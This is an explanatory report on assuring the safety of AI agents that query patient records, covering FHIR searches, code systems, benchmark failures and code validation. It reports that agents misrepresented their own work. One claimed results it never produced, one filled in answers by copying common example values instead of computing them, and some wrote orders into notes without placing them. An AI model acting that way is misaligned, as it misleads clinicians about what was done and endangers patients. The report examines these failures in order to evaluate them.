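# Safety assurance for AI agents that query patient records

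## What does an AI agent do when it queries a patient record?

An electronic health record is a digital file of a patient's diagnoses, results, medicines, notes and orders. Clinicians mostly read it one patient at a time. When they want something the screens do not offer, such as a count of everyone on a certain drug, they usually ask a data analyst to write a database query. A newer option is to ask an AI agent in ordinary English. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling software tools and using what they return. Some hospitals and health services already run such agents on real records. Clinicians do not see most of what the agent does between receiving the question and answering it.

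### How software reads a record

Software reads a patient record as a large collection of small entries rather than the set of pages a clinician sees. Many health systems give outside programs access to these entries through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for reading and writing health records. HL7, the standards organisation that publishes FHIR, calls its basic building block a resource. One resource describes the patient. A diagnosis is a Condition resource, a potassium result or a blood pressure is an Observation, and a prescription is a MedicationRequest. Resources point to one another, which saves repetition but scatters the information. For example, a prescription may include the drug's name or only a pointer to a separate Medication resource that contains it.

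A patient record is too long for a language model to read in full, so the agent has to search it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for agents, used de-identified hospital records that averaged about 9,000 resources per patient. Written out in full, an average record came to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), more than the models of the time could take in at once.

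A language model on its own only produces text. To search a patient record, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The software around the model sends the request to the record system and returns the reply. On a FHIR server, the request can be as short as `Observation?patient=123&code=9279-1`, which asks for one patient's respiratory-rate measurements. Some tools run small programs that the model writes to filter or count the results. Others change the record by placing an order or filing a note. After each reply, the model produces either another call or a final answer.

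The trajectory of a run is the full log of the task, each tool call, each response and the final answer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes this log from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message confirms a booking, but one has to check the database to find out whether the reservation exists. Similarly, an agent's report that it ordered a blood test doesn't establish that the order exists.

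### Code systems and code sets

Free text is awkward to search because one doctor may write "T2DM", another "type II diabetes" and a third "diabetic, on metformin" for the same condition. Record systems therefore attach codes to much of what clinicians enter. These codes come from code systems, which are official lists of medical concepts with identifiers.

SNOMED CT is the broadest of them. It covers nearly every kind of clinical concept, and the Australian Digital Health Agency says it has more than 350,000 active ones. Each concept has a numeric identifier (44054006 is type 2 diabetes) and a place in a hierarchy. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics* gives the example of viral pneumonia, which "is a" pneumonia, which in turn "is a" infectious disease of the lung. A query for a general concept can also return everything beneath it, provided whoever builds the query specifies this.

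ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diagnoses, is used mainly for statistics and, in many countries, for billing. LOINC identifies tests and measurements. Its publisher likens the code to a question and the result to its answer. In the tool call above, 9279-1 is the question "respiratory rate?", and the answer might be 21 breaths a minute.

Drugs need their own vocabulary because the same tablet goes by many names. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* lists five ways that source systems write one naproxen tablet. RxNorm, the American drug vocabulary, groups all five under a single identifier and links it to the ingredient, strength, dose form and branded versions. An agent constantly has to move between these levels, because a doctor may type a brand name while thinking of the ingredient, and may have prescribed a specific strength of injection pen.

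Code systems also change. The November 2026 international edition of SNOMED CT came out on October 30, according to the National Library of Medicine. A model trained on older text may produce a code that is no longer in use, and models also produce codes that never existed.

One clinical idea usually spans many codes, and the group chosen to represent it is called a code set ("value set" in FHIR). A code set for type 2 diabetes will contain 44054006, but it will probably also need codes for insulin-treated type 2 diabetes, foot ulcers due to type 2 diabetes, and many others. Someone has to decide which codes belong, and people decide differently. The June 30, 2026 version of the NHS list *Codes for diabetes type 2*, on OpenCodelists, has 23 codes, including two for diabetes in remission. An American set, Optum's *conditions_T2DM* (2023), has 220, partly because it mixes SNOMED CT with ICD-10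 billing codes. OpenCodelists warns users against treating any of its lists as a universal definition of a disease.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a family doctor types, "How many of my patients with type 2 diabetes take semaglutide?" Semaglutide is a diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic, among other names. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for NHS practices in Nottinghamshire and uses nearly the same question as an example, so the paper's code sets can illustrate the steps.

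The agent first interprets the words of the doctor's question. "My patients" could mean everyone registered at the practice or only this doctor's own list. "Take" is the word most likely to cause trouble, because a record holds prescriptions. Oracle, which sells record software to hospitals, notes in its documentation that the system may not show whether the patient ever filled or took one. The data can answer a question about what was prescribed, but if the agent substitutes that question without telling the doctor, it hasn't answered the one the doctor asked.

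Next, ClinQueryAgent finds codes by searching a local library of 16,452 ready-made concepts, each a code set with rules attached. A search for "diabetes" returns 407 concepts, and the agent has to choose among them. The right concept for type 2 diabetes holds 44054006 and 162 other codes. The one for semaglutide holds twelve drug codes and a rule that the prescription must fall within the last three months. If the doctor had typed "Ozempic", the agent would first have needed to look up the ingredient. The danger is that the agent matches a term to the wrong concept. During the Nottinghamshire trial, a pharmacist asked how many patients were on PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy), and the agent counted patients on pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug. In that query, pertuzumab's codes were valid but wrong codes, meaning real codes that do not match the patient, the test, the drug or the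 question.

With codes in hand, the agent builds the query. In plain words it comes to this:

> patients with a diagnosis code in the type 2 diabetes set
> AND a prescription code in the semaglutide set, dated within the last three months

Software then turns the logic into a database query or a series of FHIR searches. A small omission at this step can make the result wrong. For example, every prescription in FHIR has a status, and HL7's list of values includes active, on hold, cancelled, stopped and entered in error. If the query doesn't filter by status, the count includes patients whose doctor has stopped the drug and patients whose prescription was entered by mistake.

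The query then runs, and it can produce silent errors, which are mistakes that trigger no error message and yield a plausible result. Under HL7's search rules, an empty result is not an error, and a server that receives a code it does not recognize should find nothing. One mistyped drug code among the twelve would therefore drop some patients from the count and leave the rest. A server should generally ignore a filter it does not support, so too many records come back. Long results also arrive in pages. InteliChart's *FHIR Search Parameters (Required and Optional Parameters)* documents a server that returns 1,000 results per page. If 2,400 prescriptions matched, a program that read only the first page would miss 1,400 of them. To guard against ignored filters, HL7 requires servers to list the filters they applied and the receiving software to check that list, but this helps only if someone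 has built the check.

Last, the agent reports: "148 of your patients with type 2 diabetes take semaglutide." This report may not mention the three-month window, the choice of codes or the switch from "take" to "prescribed". The agent can also misreport what it did. Boyle and colleagues found that an early version of their agent would occasionally claim to have returned a result when it had only created the cohort, the group of patients that a query selects. They fixed this by rewriting the agent's instructions. Their design also keeps patient data away from the agent. The user gets a link instead, and the database runs the query under that user's own permissions. This prevents the agent from misquoting the number, but it may still have asked for the wrong one.

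### Three kinds of use, and who an error hurts

The semaglutide question selects a group of patients. Agents also answer questions about one patient, and some can write to the record. Who is at risk depends a good deal on the use.

When a doctor asks an agent for one patient's latest potassium, a wrong answer puts that patient at risk. If the agent returns last month's value as today's, or another patient's value, the patient may get a wrong dose within the hour. But the doctor knows which patient the answer is about and can open the chart.

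When an agent queries records for a group of patients, those most at risk may be the ones it leaves out. Boyle and colleagues record a real request for patients aged 75 or older, on 15 or more medicines, who have not had a medication review. A patient missing from that list gets no call from the practice and has no reason to suspect that one was due. A similar failure happened in England without AI. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) describes people who were not invited to screening for bowel, breast or cervical cancer, or for abdominal aortic aneurysm, because of an error in how their GP practices had registered them. People wrongly included on a list can also face needless appointments and worry. When managers want only a total, to check drug spending or to plan a stop-smoking service, an error sends money and staff to the wrong place,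 and it would be hard to identify the patients harmed.

Writing to the record puts the patient directly at risk. An order in the wrong chart can put two patients at risk, because one is treated needlessly and the other goes untreated. A false entry also stays in the record, where later clinicians and software can read it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a London man's AI-generated medical record wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, along with a hospital address that does not exist. He then received an invitation to diabetic screening. The tool, Anima Health's Annie, was summarising rather than answering a query, but the case shows how an error about one patient can become an error about a group. If a false diagnosis enters the record as a code, the semaglutide query will count it as if it were true.

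### Unverified clinical outputs

An unverified clinical output is one that reaches a clinician or the record before any person or software has compared it with the source data. A nurse with the chart open, a program that applies fixed rules, or a second language model could make that comparison. An unverified answer may well be correct. The 148 on the doctor's screen is unverified until, for example, an analyst recounts from the diagnoses and prescriptions themselves.

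ClinQueryAgent is a less clear case. It shows its user the logic of the query, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". Boyle and colleagues argue that this replaces the question of whether to trust the model with the question of whether the logic fits the request, which a clinician can judge. That seems right, and it should expose some bad interpretations. But the user is only comparing the query with the question, and nobody has yet looked at a patient's data, so the answer remains unverified by the definition above.

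Drafts raise a similar difficulty. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital trust in London has used a language-model tool since August 2025 to pull diagnoses and test results from records and help write discharge letters. A letter is verified only if the doctor compares the draft with the record before signing, and the signed letter doesn't show whether the doctor did that or only skimmed it.

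### Testing a model and assuring a system

Testing a model means asking it questions with known answers and scoring its replies, whereas safety assurance means gathering evidence that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use in a particular place. That system includes the model, its instructions and tools, the record server, the local code sets, the permissions, and the staff who act on the results.

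A model can do well on a test and still fail on a particular ward for reasons that have little to do with the model. The hospital data that Lee and colleagues used records respiratory rate under a local code, 220210, so a search for the correct LOINC code, 9279-1, finds nothing. The same search would work in a hospital that records its measurements under LOINC codes. Local terms can also confuse an agent. Some NHS staff in Nottinghamshire call a certain type of document a "quick", and when one of them asked for "diabetes quick", the agent could not tell what the words meant. Over time, suppliers also replace models, publishers release new editions of code systems, and hospitals upgrade their servers, and each change can invalidate an earlier test result.

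Test questions written for one country's patient records may not work with another's. Boyle and colleagues started with a published set of 108 questions written for American data. They replaced American terms with British ones, removed questions that named specific codes, removed references to time that their platform could not handle, and kept one question from each group of near-duplicates. That left 39 questions, and they had to write a new reference answer for each by hand.

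## How often do agents fail on patient-record tasks, and where?

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with set scoring rules. On patient records, the scores depend heavily on the kind of task. In autumn 2026, the best agent answered every question in one set of database look-ups. In a May 2026 test built from real doctors' consultations, the best agent completed fewer than half of its tasks. Researchers have tested the newest models on only some of these benchmarks, so a score means little without its date and model.

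### Looking up facts about one patient

MedAgentBench (2025) was an early test of agents on a FHIR server. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks from ten templates, and most take a single step, such as retrieving one lab value or placing one order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) points out that MedAgentBench checked what an agent intended to order without carrying the order out. A good score therefore showed that an agent could compose an order, but not that the order would have reached the record.

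FHIR-AgentBench, also from 2025, has 2,931 questions, each about a single patient and most simple to state. Lee and colleagues tested four models that are now well out of date: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The highest score was o4-mini's 50%, achieved when it could search repeatedly and run code on what it found. The other three scored between 44% and 47% under the same conditions.

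Agents often failed to find the entries such a question required, and often misread the entries they did find. On average, o4-mini retrieved 68% of the required entries. Without the ability to run code, it retrieved about as much (71%), but its accuracy fell to 20%, so most of that drop came from reading the data rather than finding it. Llama 3.3 retrieved 80% of the required entries but answered only 46% of questions correctly. These figures don't cleanly separate the two kinds of failure, because one question may need hundreds of entries and an agent can guess a yes-or-no answer without retrieving any.

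Lee and colleagues describe one failure in retrieving records and another in reading them. In the first, an agent was asked how many times a patient had ostomy output since a certain date. It searched the patient's procedures, found no match among 98 entries, and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, but the agent missed those measurements because the hospital stores them as observations. In the second, an agent retrieved the right prescriptions, but each one held a pointer to a separate drug entry instead of the drug's name. The agent's code looked only for the name, so the agent reported that famotidine, a stomach-acid drug, had never been prescribed during the patient's last hospital visit, although it had been prescribed once.

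Both answers of 0 were silent errors. About 24% of the benchmark's questions have an empty answer, so a clinician can't treat every zero as suspect.

### Longer clinical work

PhysicianBench, published in May 2026, is much closer to what a doctor does. Its 100 tasks cover 21 specialties and come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues rewrote these cases as instructions to an agent, altered the records further to protect patients, and had 11 physicians review the tasks. In a typical task, the agent must work out why a patient's symptoms have worsened, decide on treatment, enter the orders and save a written plan. The average task takes 27 tool calls.

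Each task runs on a fresh copy of a FHIR server, and the agent's orders change that copy, so the scoring software can check the record afterwards. The scoring uses 670 checkpoints, between six and seven per task. Code alone checks some of them, such as whether a prescription exists with the right drug, dose and frequency. For others, software calculates the right value from the record (a stroke-risk score, for example) and a language model finds the corresponding value in the agent's note. A language model also grades the agent's reasoning and written plan against a list of required points.

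GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt, the most of the 12 models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, DeepSeek V4-Pro (the best open-weight model) completed 18.7%, and Grok-4.20 came last with 5.3%. GPT-5.5 did better on diagnostic work-ups (55%) than on prescribing or treatment planning (about 41% each).

A task counts as complete only when the agent has done all of it. If an agent passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, and its misses were unrelated, it would complete only about 46% of tasks. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026), a later rerun of the benchmark, found that Claude Sonnet 5 completed 78% of the intermediate steps on average but had an estimated 17% chance of finishing a whole task at least once in three attempts. How useful such an agent is depends on who does the remaining 22% of the steps and whether they know which ones the agent missed.

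### One success or three

The 46.3% is the agent's pass@1, the share of tasks it completes on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Liu and colleagues also report pass^3, the share of tasks the agent completes in all three runs, which was 28% for GPT-5.5.

If every run of every task had the same 46.3% chance of success, independently of the others, the agent would succeed three times in a row on about 10% of tasks (0.463³ ≈ 0.10). The actual figure is nearly three times that. So the failures cluster on particular tasks, and the agent can do others nearly every time.

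Liu and colleagues give a third figure, an estimated 57.4% chance of at least one success in three tries. The estimate appears to treat a task that succeeded in one run of three as having a one-in-three chance of success each time. If so, only one way of dividing the 100 tasks fits all three figures.

| Successes in three runs | Tasks, worked out from the published figures | Tasks expected if all runs had an equal, independent 46.3% chance |
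|---|---|---|
| Three | 28 | 10 |
| Two | 21 | 35 |
| One | 13 | 40 |
| None | 38 | 15 |

A hospital could in principle find the kinds of task that an agent does reliably and restrict the agent to them. But the agent succeeded at 34 of the tasks in some runs and failed at them in others, so one successful demonstration proves little about any particular task. For the 38 tasks that it failed every time, running it again and comparing answers would not have produced a correct result.

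Some of that clustering may come from the test itself. A checkpoint that is too strict or wrong will fail the agent on every run, which produces the same results as a task the agent cannot do.

### Where the runs go wrong

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints into four groups. The table gives the average over the 12 models next to the figures for GPT-5.5.

| Type of failed checkpoint | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.5 |
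|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Action execution (orders, referrals) | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% |

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often an agent fails at each kind of step. A benchmark with more reasoning checkpoints will produce more reasoning failures. GPT-5.5's high share of documentation failures doesn't mean it writes worse notes than the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger agents attempt fuller notes and lose marks for gaps in them.

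When Liu and colleagues looked closely at the "clinical reasoning" failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they found that both models were usually broadly right but left out something specific, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare in both, so the label makes most of these failures sound worse than they were. That is reassuring about the models' medical knowledge, but the person checking the work will find a missing item harder to notice than a false one.

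In most of the action failures, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never entered it in the record, which Liu and colleagues call an "output gap". The note might mention a specialist referral that doesn't exist, and a doctor who reads only the note could reasonably assume that somebody has made it. The share of failures due to action execution barely changes between weak and strong models, which suggests that better medical reasoning won't fix these failures. Tang and Wang scored whether agents confirm key facts before acting and check afterwards that the action took effect. GPT-5.5 scored highest of their eight models on the PhysicianBench tasks, with 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

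Agents also sometimes contradicted the chart. Claude Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking a proton-pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) when the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to report what was literally written in the record. GPT-5.5 also made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better, and the researchers think the extra searching helped.

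One run by Claude Opus 4.6 shows several of these problems. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol. In the primary form, the adrenal glands have failed, and patients often also need fludrocortisone, which replaces the hormone that controls salt. In the secondary form, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still make the salt hormone. The agent retrieved a telephone note saying that she had the secondary form, caused by long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. It called the note very informative, but then wrote a plan stating that she had the primary form, largely because one blood test was high, and recommended starting fludrocortisone. Liu and colleagues note that the drug is not indicated for her and can cause low potassium, fluid overload and high blood pressure, which she had already been diagnosed with.

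They also count a missing cardiology referral as an output gap in this run, which is more debatable. The plan they print says to refer the patient if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, and many doctors would not enter that order on the first day. The wrong diagnosis is hard to excuse because the correct one was available to the agent.

### When the record cannot settle the question

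PhysicianBench rewards agents for completing tasks, but sometimes the right response is that the record doesn't settle the question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this. The benchmark, released in August 2026, has 750 cases from one American medical centre, built from 25 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and cite its evidence.

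The 16 agents tested chose the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases, with GPT-5.5 first and Claude Opus 5 just behind at 75.6%. All 16 gave definite answers too often. When the reference answer was that the record could not settle the question, they still answered yes or no 21% to 55% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, declining to answer when the record was clear, in 7% to 17% of cases.

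One case concerned a patient with cirrhosis who had become confused. An infection of the fluid in the abdomen can trigger such confusion, and doctors test for it by sampling the fluid. The record contained no such test, so the reference answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them said there was no infection. Those seven had in effect treated a missing test result as a negative one, which is similar to what happened with the zeros in FHIR-AgentBench.

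Agents also reached correct answers through shortcuts that the clinicians who wrote the scenarios had prohibited, such as inferring that something happened from an administrative code alone. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped giving credit for these answers, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%. The same shortcut may well give a wrong answer for another patient whose codes are less tidy.

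Failures clustered in particular cases here too. Chatrath and colleagues ran five agents three times each on a subset of 148 cases. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.8% accuracy and was right all three times on 63.5% of the cases, compared with about 37% if its errors were independent. It gave the same wrong answer three times on another 13.5%, and the other four agents did so on between 15% and 21%. Getting the same answer again is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's effort on each case led it to produce about 72% more text but increased its accuracy only from 71.6% to 72.3%.

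The 76% should not be taken too literally. Three AI models, including GPT-5.5, produced nearly all the reference answers, and clinicians checked a sample. The reference matched the clinician in 91% of the checked cases that had a majority answer, but when two clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases, they agreed on only 80%. The three reference models also saw the full decision rules for each scenario, while the agents under test saw only the question and a shared library of guidelines. Some of the counted errors are therefore probably reasonable disagreement, or ignorance of a rule that the agent was never given, though neither explains the case of the missing fluid test.

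### Newer models

There seem to be no published PhysicianBench scores for the GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The October 2026 rerun by Tang and Wang included Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5.5 still came first. It had a 38% chance of at least one success in three attempts, compared with 57.4% in the original study. Neither figure is comparable with the 46.3%, because both count success in any of three attempts, the only measure the rerun reports.

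A 19-point gap for the same model on the same 100 tasks is large. Tang and Wang limited the length of each model reply, which may explain part of the gap. The software and settings around a model can evidently matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 rose from 38% to 45% when Tang and Wang added software that helps the agent gather evidence, track its progress and verify its actions.

Other benchmarks cover newer models and show clear progress on structured look-ups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAgentBench*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models on 75 healthcare tasks, many of them about medical images. One group of tasks consists of 51 questions that require searches and calculations on hospital records. The agent gets the questions once in five batches and once all together, with worked examples from which it can learn the local conventions. Claude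 Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways, which shows that a current agent can get this kind of question right when it knows how the data works. The jump from 50% on FHIR-AgentBench to 100% here doesn't measure one year's progress, because the tests are different and the agents had worked examples.

The slightly older Claude Opus 5 answered 48 of the same 51 questions correctly when it got them in batches, but only 27 when it got them all at once. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that it had skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in whichever answers were most common in the worked examples. This failure is more worrying because a user who saw only the finished answer sheet could not have told which answers came from patient data.

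Agents also still struggle with open-ended searches. In another group of tasks, the agent has to find errors that the researchers inserted into eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total, without being told where to look. Claude Opus 5.5 again did best, passing four of eight.

Newer models also still do better on diagnosis than on clinical actions. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) scores the two separately on 333 clinical tasks. GPT-6 Astra got 87% of the diagnoses right but scored 39% on actions. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91% and 50%. Only 24% and 29% of their attempts, respectively, had the right diagnosis, all the required actions and all the required questions to the patient. The tasks differ from those in PhysicianBench, but the pattern is similar enough that it would be unwise to assume GPT-6 has closed the output gap.

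### What a failed checkpoint says about harm

A failed checkpoint means the agent missed something that the physicians behind the task thought it should do, but it doesn't mean a patient would have been hurt. A single miss fails the whole task, whether it is the correct diagnosis or a follow-up date that any doctor would add when reading the plan. GPT-5.5's score of 46.3% therefore doesn't mean it would endanger the other 54% of patients. Estimating the actual risk requires knowing how severe each error is and who would catch it.

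The tasks also overrepresent hard cases. Liu and colleagues chose consultations that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several sources of data, and a primary care doctor had already found each case hard enough to ask a specialist. An agent that only fetches potassium results should fail much less often.

An agent that passes can still be unsafe. A check for the right prescription may miss a second, unnecessary one, and 100 tasks are too few to reveal a dangerous mistake that happens once in a thousand runs. The total score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes an agent makes. Two agents could both complete 46% of tasks, even though one fails by not scheduling blood tests and the other by starting patients on drugs they shouldn't have.

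## What does checking an output against a code set prove?

Ordinary software can catch some of an agent's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Codes are the easiest outputs to check because they can be compared with official lists. The comparison takes a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time. But a hospital told that "the system validates every code" could take this to mean anything from "every code has the right number of digits" to "every code fits the patient". At least five different checks are called validation, and each proves more than the one above it in the table.

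| Check | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format and check digit | Mistyped codes and most made-up ones | Made-up codes that pass by luck |
| Existence in the code system | All invented codes | Retired codes and codes from another country's edition |
| Active status in the right edition on the right date | Retired and foreign codes | Current codes for the wrong thing |
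| Membership of an approved code set | Codes for a different clinical idea | A badly chosen or badly built set |
| Support in this patient's record | Codes for something the patient does not have | Errors in the record itself, or in reading it |

All five checks examine only the codes that the agent produced, so they can't detect a code that the agent left out. A query for type 2 diabetes that uses one correct code and omits twenty others will pass.

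### Format and check digit

A SNOMED CT identifier has between 6 and 18 digits. In 44054006, the code for type 2 diabetes, the final 6 is a check digit, which software can recompute from the digits before it. The 00 before the check digit marks a concept from the international edition, while a 10 would mark one that a national or other body had added.

The check digit follows a method that the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* reduces it to two lookup tables. Software goes through the digits from right to left, keeping a running value that starts at 0. One table replaces each digit with another, depending on its place in the number, and the other combines that replacement with the running value. If the running value ends at 0, the number passes. The combining rule is the arithmetic of turning and flipping a pentagon, in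 which the order of the moves matters. This helps the method catch swapped digits.

Here is the calculation for 44054006 and for a copy with one digit changed, 44055006.

| Place, from the right | 44054006: digit → replacement | Running value | 44055006: digit → replacement | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 → 6 | 6 | 6 → 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 → 1 | 5 | 0 → 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 → 5 | 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 |
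| 4 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 5 → 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 → 2 | 2 | 5 → 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 → 4 | 1 | 0 → 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 → 8 | 9 | 4 → 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 → 9 | 0 | 4 → 9 | 4 |

The real code ends at 0 and passes. The altered copy departs from it at the fourth place, ends at 4 and fails.

Verhoeff designed the method for people who copy numbers by hand. According to SNOMED International, it catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits, and misses only 2% to 3% of the errors that people typically make. A language model writing a code from memory may go wrong in other ways, so that figure does not carry over. A number the model made up at random would have about a one in ten chance of passing, because exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the running value to 0, whatever the earlier digits are.

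A pass also doesn't show that a code has the intended meaning. The code for type 1 diabetes, 46635009, passes even if the agent should have returned the code for type 2. SNOMED International's *SCTID representation* warns that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its number.

ICD-10 codes have no check digit, so one wrong digit can easily produce another real code. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a note about pain in the left knee. The paper's model, a version of Claude 3 Haiku with extra training, produced M25.561, the code for pain in the right knee, instead of M25.562, the code for the left. Both codes are current, so a lookup would have accepted either one.

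Yuan and colleagues caught this error by having software list the codes close to M25.561 in the ICD-10 hierarchy and a language model compare them with the note. The model chose M25.562. A simpler check might also have worked. The original output had the correct description next to the wrong code, so software could have compared that description with the code's official name. This is a good reason to make an agent write out the name of every code it uses.

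### Existence, and how often models invent codes

Looking up each code in the official list catches every invented code, which is any code the model produces that the code system does not contain. In a search, this exposes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invent codes. All three models now have successors. The data were 272 hospital discharge summaries, 68 of them set aside for testing. The models had to attach SNOMED CT codes to the medical phrases in the text. In three of the four set-ups, they had to write the codes from memory.

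About 11% to 19% of the codes that the models produced without lookup did not exist in the American edition of SNOMED CT. The share was 19% to 55% when counting each different code only once.

The two figures differ because real codes repeat more than invented ones do. Suppose a model codes 100 phrases. It gives 85 of them real codes, but only 30 different ones, because common conditions such as high blood pressure recur. It gives each of the other 15 phrases a different invented code. Invented codes then make up 15% of all the codes assigned (15 of 100) but 33% of the different codes (15 of 45). Born and colleagues found a few invented codes that recurred often and a great many that appeared only once or a few times.

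The lower figure is the better guide for someone reading one coded entry. The higher figure probably matters more to anyone who asks a model to write a code set from memory, because a code set lists each code once, but the study did not test that task.

Most of the invented codes would have failed even the format check. By the published figures for distinct codes, 96% to 99% broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. The paper's conclusion puts the share at about a third, but its own tables contradict this. Random numbers would fail the check-digit test only about 90% of the time. The invented codes may fail more often because some are real codes with one digit changed, which always fail.

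All three models had the most trouble with short laboratory abbreviations, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. The Claude models tended to invent codes that looked like SNOMED CT codes or give outdated ones. GPT-5.2 often switched to a different code system. For MCV it sometimes gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that measurement, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Both codes pass LOINC's own check-digit test. A checker that accepted a real code from any system would therefore accept the tumour code for MCV.

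The models invented a larger share of their distinct codes when they were given the exact phrases to code. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 25%, when it picked out the phrases itself, to 34%. The instructions may be part of the reason, because they required a code for every phrase, whereas a model that picks its own phrases can skip the ones it cannot code. An agent's instructions should at least allow the answer "no code found".

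### What remains after the invented codes are gone

The same test, with the phrases supplied, also gives an idea of how many errors an existence check misses. The middle column below follows from the other two.

| Model, writing codes from memory | Invented codes | Existing codes that differ from the reference | Codes that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
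| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | 39% |

Deleting every invented code would have removed less than half of the errors for each of the three models. Only 35% of GPT-5.2's other codes matched the reference.

There is some reason to doubt the reference answers, however. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding system, and they re-annotated the test data with their company's own engine. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove links that looked wrong, which took out 13% of the engine's annotations. They acknowledge that this favours their product in any comparison of accuracy, but they accept the bias because they were mainly interested in invented codes. That seems fair for the invention rates, since anyone can check a code against a published edition, but the bias makes the other two columns much weaker evidence.

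In one of their examples, a summary listed a creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. The original annotation used the code for a creatinine measurement in general, and the new one uses the code for creatinine in blood serum. A model that gave the general code would have been right under the original annotation and wrong under the new one. When the researchers gave partial credit for codes close in meaning, every general-purpose model scored much higher, so many of the mismatched codes were close to the correct ones. These mismatches can still matter in a search, because a query for one creatinine code will not necessarily find results stored under the other.

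### The right edition and the right date

HL7 explains that no single release of SNOMED CT contains every code. National centres distribute the international edition with their own additions, so a check that a code exists has to specify both an edition and a release date.

In the study by Born and colleagues, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes that models wrote from memory had once been valid but were now inactive. The models also mixed codes from different organisations. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the phrases to code, it used additions from two bodies, Britain's NHS and the American health company Kaiser Permanente. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used additions from as many as ten. Such codes have correct check digits and may have the right meaning, but a search for them will find nothing at a hospital that does not use them.

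A check should not reject every inactive code. An agent searching ten years of records may need codes that have since been retired, because retiring a code does not change the entries doctors have already made. For searches, the check should be whether the code was active on the date of the entry. If an agent adds a diagnosis today, the code should be active today.

### Choosing from a list instead of writing from memory

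A system can avoid most invented codes by having the model choose from search results instead of writing codes itself. In the fourth set-up that Born and colleagues tried, the model picked out a phrase, a search tool returned the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose one. GPT-5.2 produced no invented codes, and the two Claude models produced one each.

But the models' recall, the share of the reference codes they found, was only 23% to 25%. The same models had reached 32% to 55% when they picked out the phrases themselves and wrote the codes from memory. Precision, the share of a model's codes that were right, fell from around 70% to between 16% and 20%.

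These results probably understate what lookup can do. The researchers did not tune the search, and five candidates is a short list. The search index also contained only each concept's formal name, which is a poor match for abbreviations like MCV. Choosing from candidates did better than writing from memory on another of the study's measures, which weights rare and common concepts equally.

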